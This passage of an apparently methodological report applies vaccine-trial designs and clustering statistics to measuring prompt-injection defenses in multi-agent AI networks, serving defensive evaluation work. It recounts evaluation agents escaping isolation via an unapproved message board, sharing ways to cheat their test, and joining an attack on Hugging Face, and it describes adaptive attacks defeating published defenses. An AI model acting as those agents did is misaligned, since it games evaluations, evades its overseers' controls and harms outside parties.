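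*Designs for Vaccine Studies* gives the final results for cases that appeared at least ten days after randomization. No cases occurred among people vaccinated in the immediate rings, and 16 occurred among eligible people in seven of the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.9% to 100%. Because vaccinated people in the immediate rings also had vaccinated neighbours, this estimate measures the total effect and doesn't isolate the protection from each person's own vaccination.

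A company with thousands of agent teams could use the same design. When monitoring confirms that an attack has compromised an agent, the company lists the agents that exchanged messages or documents with it, and any agents that those agents contacted. The company then randomly assigns this ring to be hardened immediately or after a delay. Since attacks on agents can spread within minutes, the delay might be an hour instead of three weeks. The trial can pause when there are no attacks and resume when one appears.

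The Ebola trial had no control vaccine, so everyone knew which rings had been vaccinated. A company could avoid this weakness by giving agents in the delayed rings a neutral prompt. It could also measure all four effects by randomizing agents within each ring, though this would leave some agents unprotected next to a known attack. Even then, a busy orchestrator could belong to many rings at once, so the rings would affect each other. The results would also apply only to attacks that the company can detect, because an undetected attack never produces a ring.

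### Running the same network under every arm

Evaluators can run one scenario from the protocol in all ten kinds of network, with the same task, attack, entry point and starting files. We call this matched replay. Epidemiologists can't do this with a town, because they can't return it to its original state after an epidemic to see what would have happened without the vaccine.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) used a matched design to study a question unrelated to security. Groups of connected agents searched a landscape for the spot with the highest payoff. The researchers compared five kinds of agent, two of them language models, in eight network layouts and at three levels of difficulty. They created 20 landscapes for each level and used the same ones for every combination of agent and layout, for a total of 2,400 games. Differences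 between layouts therefore couldn't come from some layouts having easier landscapes. The language models kept no memory between rounds except what the researchers put in the prompt, so the researchers controlled exactly what information each one had.

Evaluators can also start a replay in the middle of a run, as they would to measure the susceptibility effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes an operation that replaces the agent's model from a chosen step onward. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) freezes the context and memory up to the chosen step, so random variation in earlier steps can't affect the comparison.

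A replay needs its own control, because stopping and restarting a run might change the result. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests whether changing one action would have made a failed task succeed, also replays the agent's original action through the same procedure. This "placebo" shows how often the agent would have recovered anyway. An evaluation of hardening would need replays in which the evaluators restore the unhardened agent and change nothing.

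### What replay leaves to chance

Testing hardened and unhardened networks on the same scenarios removes differences between scenarios, but outcomes still vary between runs because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose an attack compromises an unhardened network in 80% of runs on half the scenarios and in 20% on the other half, and hardening lowers both figures by 10 percentage points. Score each run 1 if the network is compromised and 0 if it isn't. If evaluators compare one hardened and one unhardened run on different random scenarios, the variance of the difference is 0.49. If both runs use the same scenario, it falls to 0.31. Matching therefore removes 37% of the variance. The other 63% comes from the models' own randomness, and evaluators can reduce it only by repeating runs.

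Giving both runs the same random seed does not solve this. A protective prompt changes the probability of every word the agent might write, so the same random numbers soon produce different text. The other agents then receive different messages, and the two runs diverge. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations between people and chatbots, and treats it as a spillover over time because each turn affects later ones.

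Evaluators might try to keep the runs from diverging by giving the hardened agent the messages that other agents wrote in the unhardened run. This holds exposure fixed, so it is suitable for measuring the susceptibility effect. It can't measure the indirect effect, because the other agents can't respond to what the hardened agent does. Measuring that effect requires rerunning every agent from the point where the runs diverge.

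Replay also works only if evaluators can restore the whole starting state. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles that a text record of the run can't overcome. For example, an agent can't unsend a real email, and a web search may return different pages the next day. *ReplayRCA* deals with this by using a simulated environment. Before changing anything, it repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. Evaluators of agent networks could make the same check and report how many replays failed it. If a replay fails, they should drop that scenario from every arm, because dropping it from only one would undo the matching.

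## When agents or test runs influence one another

Running a network of eight agents 40 times produces 320 outcomes, but these outcomes are not independent. An attack that compromises one agent can spread to its teammates. Agents in the same run also share a task and an attack, so their outcomes would tend to be alike even if they never communicated. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* describes both sources of similarity in vaccine trials, where members of a cluster share habits that affect their risk and also infect one another.

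Ignoring this similarity makes results look more certain than they are. If runs that evaluators believe are separate affect one another, the assumption of partial interference fails, and the estimates themselves can be wrong.

### How much evidence a run provides

Statisticians measure similarity within clusters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters:

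ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

An ICC of 0 means that agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs. An ICC of 1 means that all agents in a run have the same outcome. With m agents per run, correlation multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

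design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of agents divided by the design effect. If the ICC is 0.3 in the 40 runs of eight agents, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, and the 320 agents provide as much information as about 103 independent ones. The confidence interval is 76% wider than it would be for 320 independent agents, because its width grows with the square root of the design effect.

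Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size. With 80 agents per run instead of eight, it rises only from 103 to 130, whereas doubling the number of eight-agent runs raises it to 206. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) similarly advise medical researchers that they gain more from adding clusters than from enlarging them. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to teams of agents that answer questions together. Their answers become correlated because agents conform to one another, and if the correlation stays at c as the team grows, the team is never worth more than 1/c independent agents.

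Correlation between agents also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a system fails in 1% of trials, evaluators need 299 independent trials to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. A test of 320 agents with no compromises seems to meet this standard. But if correlation makes those agents equivalent to only 103 independent trials, a system with a 1% failure rate would still show no failures roughly 36% of the time.

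Correlation between agents in the same network affects the precision of the four vaccine effect estimates differently. In the earlier example, 20 networks of ten agents have half their agents hardened and another 20 have none. The next table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals in percentage points, first treating every agent as independent and then assuming an ICC of 0.3.

| Effect | Estimate | Agents treated as independent | ICC of 0.3 |
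|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15 | 5 to 25 | 6 to 24 |
| Indirect | 25 | 14 to 36 | 7 to 43 |
| Total | 40 | 31 to 49 | 24 to 56 |
| Overall | 32.5 | 24 to 41 | 16 to 49 |

The direct effect becomes slightly more precise because it compares agents in the same runs. If an attack spreads widely in one run, it raises the rates for both hardened and unhardened agents, and much of the increase cancels out. The other three effects compare different runs, so this variation between runs does not cancel. An experiment can therefore be large enough to measure how well hardening protects the hardened agents but too small to show whether it protects their neighbours.

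Evaluators have to estimate the ICC from a pilot or borrow it from similar studies. *The ring vaccination trial* assumed an ICC of 0.05 in planning the Ebola ring trial. At that value, the design effect would be only 1.35 for a team of eight but nearly 6 for a cluster of 100. Hemming and Taljaard note that the ICC for a yes-or-no outcome also depends on how common the outcome is, so an estimate from a weak attack may not apply to a strong one.

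### Many small outbreaks and a few large ones

Attacks that spread can produce a high ICC because they tend to either die out at once or reach most of the network. *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* describes this pattern for infectious diseases. When the reproduction number R₀ is above 1, outbreak sizes form two groups with few in between, although the groups are less distinct when R₀ is close to 1. The first infected person may by chance infect nobody, or the infection may get past its first few steps and then spread until few susceptible people remain.

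*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives a standard formula for the chance of a large outbreak that starts with I infected individuals:

P(large outbreak) = 1 − (1/R₀)^I

At an R₀ of 2, one compromised agent leads to a large outbreak half the time, and three do so 87.5% of the time. These figures come from models in which some individuals stay infectious much longer than others. If every compromised agent instead makes five contacts and each succeeds 40% of the time, R₀ is still 2, but the chance of a large outbreak from one agent is 89%. Evaluators should therefore count how often large outbreaks occur in their own runs rather than infer this from R₀.

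In a team of eight, half the runs might end with one compromised agent and the other half with seven. The average compromise rate is then 50%, though no single run comes close to it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is exactly 0.5 and the design effect is 4.5, so 40 runs give about as much information as 71 independent agents. Small experiments on this team would be very unreliable. With five runs per arm and a defense that does nothing, the two arms would differ by 45 percentage points or more in about 11% of experiments. Estimating the average in one arm to within 10 points takes about 54 runs.

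The choice of which runs to average also matters. In a study of epidemics on changing networks, *Contact-Based Model for Epidemic Spreading on Temporal Networks* excludes outbreaks that reach less than 20% of the population before calculating the average size. That is reasonable for studying how large epidemics get, but in a security evaluation it could hide the whole benefit of a defense. If hardening halves the chance of a large outbreak in the team of eight, from 50% to 25%, the average share of agents compromised falls from 50% to 31%, but the average among large outbreaks remains seven of eight. Evaluators should publish the number of compromised agents in every run, or at least the share of runs with a large outbreak, the average size of those outbreaks and the average over all runs. They should also choose the threshold for "large" before seeing the results.

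Well-connected agents can make outcomes still more variable. Staples, Ogburn and Onnela (2015), in *Incorporating Contact Network Structure in Cluster Randomized Trials*, simulated infections in several kinds of network. When infected individuals could reach all their contacts at once, networks with a few highly connected members had rare but very large outbreaks, and trials in them were less likely to detect a real effect. When infected individuals could reach only one contact at a time, the kind of network made no difference. An orchestrator that broadcasts messages to every specialist resembles the first case.

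### How many runs to plan

The usual sample size calculation takes the number of independent agents needed and multiplies it by the design effect. Evaluators would need about 55 independent agents per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in average compromise from 50% to 25%. With eight agents per run, the number of runs needed depends heavily on the ICC.

| ICC | Design effect | Runs needed per arm |
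|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 55 |

At an ICC of 0.3, doubling the size of each team to 16 would reduce the number of runs needed only from 22 to 19. These figures assume that the two arms use different scenarios. Matched scenarios would require fewer runs.

The formula is least reliable for small experiments and for very rare or very common outcomes, and Hemming and Taljaard recommend simulating the trial in those cases. Staples and colleagues found that the standard formula was cautious for most of their networks when clusters were fully separate, but too optimistic for networks with highly connected members that could infect all their contacts at once. Evaluators can simulate a planned experiment with little compute by drawing runs at random from a pilot, reducing the number of compromised agents by the effect they hope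 to detect, and counting how often the analysis detects it.

### Shuffling runs instead of agents

*Analyzing nested experimental designs* explains the permutation test, which lets evaluators check for an effect without assuming a particular distribution of outbreak sizes. Evaluators shuffle the treatment labels, recalculate the difference between the groups, and repeat this for many or all possible arrangements. The p-value is the share of arrangements that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The shuffling has to match how treatments were assigned. If evaluators assigned whole runs to a defense, they have to shuffle whole runs, because agents from different runs are not interchangeable.

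With few runs, the difference between hardened and unhardened systems may not be statistically significant even if every hardened run has fewer compromised agents than every unhardened run. Suppose the attack compromises one, two and three agents in three hardened runs, and five, six and eight in three unhardened runs. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs to label as hardened. Only the actual labeling and its reverse give a difference this large, so a permutation test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three runs per arm.

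| Runs per arm | Smallest p-value, different scenarios in each arm | Smallest p-value, same scenarios in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The last column is higher because evaluators who run each scenario once per arm can swap labels only within a scenario. They therefore need at least six matched scenarios to get a p-value below 0.05, compared with at least four runs per arm without matching. Hemming and Taljaard consider such small trials possible in theory but much less likely to be useful. They also recommend adjusting conventional methods for small samples when a trial has fewer than about 40 clusters.

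A permutation test checks whether hardening changed any outcome. Evaluators might shuffle the hardened and unhardened labels among the agents within each run to test the direct effect, but a small p-value would not prove that hardening protects the agents that receive it. A defense that only makes compromised agents less infectious could also produce a small p-value because of the differences in exposure that Eck and colleagues described.

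### Thirty rounds of conversation

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues with eight copies of Qwen3-122B is the most direct test of whether interacting agents still behave like separate samples. The copies differed only in their private briefings. They discussed a budget for community grants in one scenario and for helping a company's workforce adapt to AI in the other. They answered the ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the discussion. Drift is the sum of the changes in five personality scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

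| What the copies did after the briefing | Runs per scenario | Drift, community grants | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in the first scenario and 0.912 in the second, or about 0.18 points per personality score. The researchers tested these differences by shuffling runs between the conditions with and without conversation. In the first scenario, all eight runs with conversation drifted more than any of the five without it, which is the most extreme of 1,287 possible arrangements (p = 0.0008). In the second scenario, p = 0.0039. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the questionnaires with the model's random word choice switched off, so random answers do not explain it.

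Copies that wrote privately for 30 rounds, with the same number of model calls, showed 75% to 78% of the extra drift, so most of it did not require conversation. The remaining differences of 0.23 and 0.20 could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a long history changes how copies answer, but only weak evidence that other agents' messages add to the change.

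The same experiment also shows that even a large effect can be statistically inconclusive when there are few runs. In a version that stored conversations in a simpler form, the researchers compared three runs with conversation to three with neither conversation nor briefings. The difference in the first scenario was 1.708, the largest they reported for Qwen3-122B, but its p-value was 0.10, the smallest possible with three runs per arm.

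Drift alone does not prove Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that each interacting population is one replicate, since eight agents could each change a great deal without becoming more alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how alike the agents within a run are, was small in their data: −0.08 and 0.03 in the runs with conversation, and 0.13 and 0.04 in the runs with briefings only. The largest design effect, 1.91, came from copies that never spoke to one another. However, each estimate rests on only five to eight runs, so the true correlations could be considerably higher. The copies in the conversation runs also formed two groups that did not talk to each other, so a whole-run correlation could miss similarity within each group.

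Other measurements do show mutual influence. When the researchers asked the copies for their views on the budget, members of the same group used increasingly similar words over the 30 rounds, compared with members of the other group. This did not happen among copies that wrote alone.

Evaluators should still treat the run as the unit of analysis in security tests, even though the ICC on this questionnaire was low, because the agents could influence one another and evaluators cannot know in advance by how much. An attack that copies itself from agent to agent creates dependence much more directly than a conversation about budgets does, so evaluators should measure the ICC of compromise rather than reuse one from a questionnaire.

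### Test runs that can reach one another

Everything so far assumes that runs are separate. Besides testing how models respond to unsafe work from another agent, Wu and colleagues checked this assumption in public software for evaluating agents. They examined 14 deployments, covering agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or call business services. For each, they traced which networks, files, accounts and applications runs shared, and tested selected cases in five small experiments.

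| Evaluation software | What runs shared or kept separate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on a shared network | Text passed from one run to another in a test |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | A workspace shared by attempts at the same task | One attempt overwrote another's files in a test |
| WebArena with BrowserGym | The same web applications and accounts | Read from the source code |
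| Harbor | A separate network for each run | One run could not read from another in a test |
| Inspect, automatically generated setup | No network access | Read from the source code |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | A fresh copy of the data for each run | Two copies stayed independent in a test |

Separate containers alone do not guarantee that test runs stay separate. A container is a closed-off software environment in which a program runs as if it had a computer to itself. In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers created three new random strings in one container and read all three from another that had no copy of them. The transfer failed when they disabled the second container's network.

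The shared workspace in SWE-bench Pro affected scoring, not the agents' work. Even agents that were fully isolated during a run could have their results mixed up afterwards. For WebArena, the researchers point out that the software schedules dependent tasks in order and does not run repeated attempts in parallel, which should reduce interference. But anything an agent leaves in a shared application could still carry over into a later run.

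The audit shows where contact is possible but does not establish that it happened. The researchers used no language models in the tests and told the receiving container where to find the sender, so the results do not show whether an agent would discover the connection. They also chose the deployments deliberately, so the audit does not provide an estimate of how common such connections are across evaluations.

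### The message board between evaluation runs

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate runs of a cybersecurity skills test and meant to isolate them from one another. Between July 8 and 13, 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

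OpenAI's technical report describes earlier contact between agents. Each run was supposed to have its own isolated container, but many runs used the same internal service for installing software. Starting in May, agents left notes for one another on that service. Some information remained available to agents in later evaluations, so a run could affect later ones. OpenAI restricted the service in early July and resumed the evaluations on July 7. Agents set up the new board the next day.

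One run's result could then depend on what agents in other runs did. Agents shared ways to cheat on the test, and some ran experiments that might ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined the attack. Each agent had read messages from others already taking part, so for estimating how often the model attacks outside companies, the board is closer to one observation than to 533. An evaluator who treated the agents as independent would get an estimate that looked much more precise than it was.

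The incident shows that agents can find and use connections that evaluators overlooked. It gives no estimate of how much contact between runs would bias a comparison of defenses, because it involved neither prompt injection nor such a comparison. Fresh files might not have removed everything the July runs had in common, because, according to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July board used a model that had been in training while the earlier notes were circulating.

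### How leakage changes the four effects

Contact between runs usually makes the two sets of networks more alike. Suppose that, in the 40-network example, a fraction λ of each agent's contacts are with the other set of networks. If an agent's risk is proportional to its exposure, the rates for unhardened agents become:

observed r(B) = (1 − λ) × r(B) + λ × r(A, unhardened)

observed r(A, unhardened) = (1 − λ) × r(A, unhardened) + λ × r(B)

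Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the observed indirect effect, in percentage points, is the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2λ. In this example, hardened agents always have 40% of the risk of their unhardened neighbours, which gives these results on the ratio scale.

| Contacts with the other set | r(B) | r(A, unhardened) | r(A, hardened) | Direct | Indirect | Total | Overall |
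|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 20% | 45% | 30% | 12% | 60% | 33% | 73% | 53% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 15% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 30% |

Leakage pulls the indirect effect toward zero and the total effect toward the direct effect. Evaluators who saw only the last row would conclude that hardening protects the agents that have it but not their neighbours, when it halves the neighbours' risk. The calculation leaves out further spread. In a real outbreak, an attack that leaked into a partly hardened network could then spread inside it, making the two sets even more alike.

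Simulations by Staples and colleagues fit this pattern. As the share of connections running between paired clusters approached half, the treated and untreated clusters became nearly indistinguishable, and the chance of detecting a real effect fell almost to zero. They also divided a mobile phone network into hypothetical clusters by postal code and found that up to 45% of connections crossed between treatment and control. Leakage from outside the experiment has a similar effect on ratios, as Ali and colleagues suspected in Kolkata. If outside sources compromised a further 10% of all unhardened agents in both sets, the rates would be 60% and 35%, and the indirect effect would fall from 50% to 42%.

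Mixing between the sets hides a defense's effect most when the defense works by reducing onward transmission. *HIV Treatment as Prevention* makes this point about trials in neighbouring communities. Male circumcision lowers a man's own risk of infection, so sexual contact between communities should reduce its measured effect only modestly. Antiretroviral treatment makes infected people less infectious, and with enough mixing it might have no visible effect. Similarly, a prompt that stops agents from forwarding instructions does not lower those agents' own risk of compromise, so if half of all contacts crossed between the sets, its total effect would appear to be zero.

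Leakage can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose evaluators test all the partly hardened networks first, then the unhardened ones, and forget to clear the document store in between. Malicious documents from the first set could raise the rate in the second from 50% to 60%, and the indirect effect would appear to be 58% instead of 50%. Testing in the opposite order would hide part of the benefit. Random order prevents a consistent bias in either direction, but it doesn't stop the contamination.

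A permutation test on randomly assigned runs remains valid even with leakage, because if hardening changes nothing, no other assignment would have changed any outcome, however closely the runs were connected. But leakage makes the test less likely to detect a real effect and distorts the estimate of the effect's size.

### Detecting and preventing leaks

Evaluators can look for leaks by giving each run a canary string, random text that appears nowhere else, and searching the logs of all other runs for it. In the office team, each run's fraudulent invoice could name a different bank account. If the payments agent in run 12 tries to pay the account from run 7, the attack must have passed from run 7 to run 12. An account number is a better canary than an arbitrary phrase because an agent that rewrites the attack in its own words still has to keep the number for the payment to work. Canaries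 can miss contact that changes behavior without copying any text, such as general advice on how to avoid a filter.

Before the experiment, evaluators can test the connections, as Wu and colleagues did. To do this, they write a new string from one run through every tool the agents have, then try to read it from a second run. They should repeat the test with a run that starts after the first has ended, since the notes at OpenAI outlasted the runs that produced them. If the second run can't read the string, that rules out only the routes the evaluators tried.

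To keep runs from influencing one another, evaluators need to give each run its own network, accounts, credentials and scoring folder, in addition to the resets in the earlier protocol. Agents that need to install software or search the web can use read-only copies of the packages and pages, so that they can't leave anything for other agents. Evaluators should also delete each old environment instead of asking agents to clean up.

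Evaluators can check the whole system by mixing in some runs that contain no attack (a no-attack arm), preferably with unhardened agents because a leaked attack is most likely to compromise them. Any compromise in these runs must come from a leak, a scoring error or an agent's own mistake. Evaluators can use the canary to identify leaks, because only a leaked attack would contain another run's account number. If none of 40 such runs is compromised, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 7.2% of runs would be affected, so a small no-attack arm cannot rule out occasional leaks.

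Statistical evidence can reveal leaks that leave no recognizable text. *Extension of efficacy range for targeted malaria-elimination interventions due to spillover effects* examined a trial in Namibia that had no buffer zones between clusters, and tested whether the number of cases in one cluster depended on the number in adjacent clusters. For agents, the equivalent of adjacent clusters would be runs that took place at the same time or on the same machine. A correlation between these runs could also come from something harmless, such as a temporary change in the model provider's service. To check, evaluators can repeat some of the runs with nothing else running. If the compromise rate changes, the runs were probably affecting one another.

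If evaluators find a leak, they should fix it and repeat the experiment where they can. Removing only the runs that a leaked attack compromised would bias the results, because runs that received the attack and resisted it would stay in. If evaluators can't repeat the experiment, they can treat all connected runs as one cluster, which accounts for the dependence between them but may leave very few clusters. They can also use the logs to estimate the share of contacts that crossed between arms and reverse the earlier calculation. With 20% of contacts crossing, an observed indirect effect of 15 points implies a true effect of 15 / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 25 points. This correction depends on a simple model, so evaluators should also publish the uncorrected figure.

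## When the attacker adapts to the defense

The main objection to using vaccine study designs for AI agents is that attackers can plan. People in a vaccine trial meet whatever strains are circulating, which nobody designed to get past the vaccine. Viruses do evolve to escape immunity, but only through mutation and selection. Someone attacking a network of agents can read about its defense, try hundreds of attacks on a copy and use the one that works. A defense could therefore stop every attack in an evaluation and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

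### Fixed and adapted attacks

Evaluators can answer part of this objection by stating which attacks an effect refers to. For a fixed-attack effect, they choose a set of attacks in advance and run the same set in every arm. For an adapted-attack effect, they search for new attacks against each arm, with an equal budget, and use what each search finds. If F is the fixed set and S(arm, b) is the result of a search with budget b against that arm, the two effects are:

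- Fixed-attack effect: 1 − r(hardened, F) / r(unhardened, F)
- Adapted-attack effect: 1 − r(hardened, S(hardened, b)) / r(unhardened, S(unhardened, b))

In the fixed version, only the defense differs between arms. The adapted version also includes the attacker's response to the defense. The indirect, total and overall effects then require a separate attack search for each kind of network. The direct effect compares hardened and unhardened agents in the same network, so both face the attack that the search found against that network.

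Suppose evaluators test three defenses in 100 scenarios. They first run one standard attack per scenario, then give an automated attacker 200 attempts per scenario against each defense.

| Defense | Success of standard attacks | Fixed-attack effect | Success of adapted attacks | Adapted-attack effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | 90% | – |
| Detector trained on known attacks | 2% | 96% | 81% | 10% |
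| Check of each action against the user's task | 15% | 70% | 36% | 60% |
| Short warning | 25% | 50% | 63% | 30% |

The detector ranks first against standard attacks and last against adapted ones, because it recognises familiar wording, which the attacker can change. The fixed-attack effect measures how much a defense reduces harm from attacks already in circulation, such as one malicious email sent to thousands of businesses. The adapted-attack effect measures how much protection remains against someone who targets a particular company's system and can make 200 attempts.

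In a network, an attacker can also change the attack's route. For example, the attacker can plant the fraudulent request in a supplier file that the records agent reads, instead of emailing it to the hardened mail agent. Indirect effects are especially vulnerable to this kind of adaptation.

### Published defenses under adapted attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adapted attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defended against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. PIGuard, a separate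 detector, did somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

Measuring the adapted-attack effect would also require an equal search for attacks against each undefended model, but these success rates still limit how large the effect can be. An undefended model's rate can't exceed 100%, so a defended rate of 96% means an effect of at most 4%, and 71% means at most 29%. The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defense.

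*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adapted attacks on the same defenses. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adapted attack 41.8%. Some of this rise may come from the choice of test cases, because the researchers ran fixed attacks on 420 cases and adapted attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Their own defense, which trains a model to check its actions against the user's task, kept the success rate of every adapted attack below 10%.

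*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to the comparison needed to measure the adapted-attack effect. The researchers trained an attacker for each target model and reported its success against an undefended version and two defended ones. The results measure that effect if each version faced an attacker trained against it, but if all three faced the same attacker, they measure how well one set of attacks transfers.

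### What the public competition measured

The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues let hundreds of people adapt their attacks. Participants saw the agent's conversation and the exact harmful action they had to cause, then wrote text for one fixed place in an email, file or web page. The website hid the models' names. The organisers asked companies to switch off filters around their models, so the results reflect the models more than the products.

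The success rates per attempt don't show how many scenarios each model failed in. Attempts succeeded 94% less often against Claude Opus 4.5 than against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, which is only 65% fewer scenarios for Opus 4.5. Effort was unequal in both comparisons, because participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes.

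Dziemian and colleagues then reran a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could reuse attacks on several models, which may have inflated these transfer rates.

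Evaluators who collect attacks by breaking unhardened agents could therefore greatly overestimate a defense. They would overestimate it further if they then ran those attacks only on hardened agents. When the researchers reran attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had broken, the success rate was at least 50%, but many attacks failed the second time. A defense that does nothing could therefore appear to stop up to half of them. Rerunning the attacks on both unhardened and hardened agents removes this bias.

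### The cost of finding an attack

By late 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models resisted more than 99% of the attacks from this competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether new attacks could still succeed. They gave 16 attacking agents a shared notebook and up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents' goal was to trigger an unrelated and often harmless tool call, so a model could not pass just by recognising dangerous actions. The researchers switched off defenses outside the Gemini models.

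| Attacking model and budget | Scenarios broken, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Scenarios broken, Gemini 4 Argon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | 27% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | 66% | 13% | 80% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts | 90% | 34% | 62% |

This experiment compares two models, not one with and without hardening, but it still shows that an adapted-attack effect has no single value. Gemini 4 Argon's advantage over Gemini 3.8 Flash shrinks from 100% to 62% as the attacker becomes stronger and gets more attempts. An unchanged defense can also become less effective as attackers gain access to better models. Evaluators should therefore report the attacking model and the date along with the budget.

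*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports how much effort it took to develop a spreading attack against each model, counting each run of a candidate attack on a simulated group of people and their assistants as one job. The search was meant to continue until an attack reached a second assistant in more than half of the development runs.

| Model | Jobs | Cost of calls to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
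| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | Attack found |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | Attack found |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | Attack found |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | Attack found |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | Stopped to save money |

When the researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6, attacks were reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. At the same stage with Luna, the figure was about 10%, and it then stayed near zero for roughly 1,500 more jobs before rising. The researchers conclude that their failure with Grok 4.6 reflects a limited budget and does not show immunity. The later rise with Luna makes this plausible, but it doesn't establish that a longer search on Grok 4.6 would have succeeded.

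If the researchers had stopped every search after 571 jobs, Luna would have looked resistant too. The attack that infected 38% of Luna assistants took 37 times as many jobs as the one for GPT-OSS-120B, so comparing the models' infection rates understates the difference in robustness. Comparing the cost of reaching the same standard is more informative. Luna cost $199 to attack, excluding the cost of the AI agent that ran the search. That is over 100 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B, but it would deter few serious attackers.

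A failed search for attacks can also reflect a weak search method. *RAISED* (2026) tried to adapt attacks to its defense with an existing tool, but the tool's score stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defense, so the tool had nothing to improve on. The paper did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited its claims to fixed attacks.

### Reporting success against effort

Evaluators can show the effect of budget by plotting the share of scenarios broken after each number of attempts, with one curve per arm. This needs no extra runs. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, calculates success after one, three and five attempts from the same sequences. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead predicts how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate.

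Another option is the cost per success, which *TRACE* (2026) calculates by dividing the attacker's average spending by the success rate. Suppose an attacker has up to 100 attempts per scenario. Against unhardened agents, it breaks 80 of 100 scenarios after 25 attempts on average and uses all 100 attempts on each of the other 20. It makes an average of 40 attempts per scenario, or 50 per success. Against hardened agents, it breaks 20 scenarios after 50 attempts on average and fails in the other 80. It makes an average of 90 attempts per scenario, or 450 per success. Hardening reduces successes by 75% and increases the attempts per success ninefold.

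These measures of effort depend on when the search stops. A search that fails after 100 attempts shows only that an attack takes more than 100, so evaluators should also report how many searches ended without success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and effort in one score by giving less credit to attacks that took more steps. Such a score is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show whether a defense reduced the number of successful attacks or only increased the steps they took.

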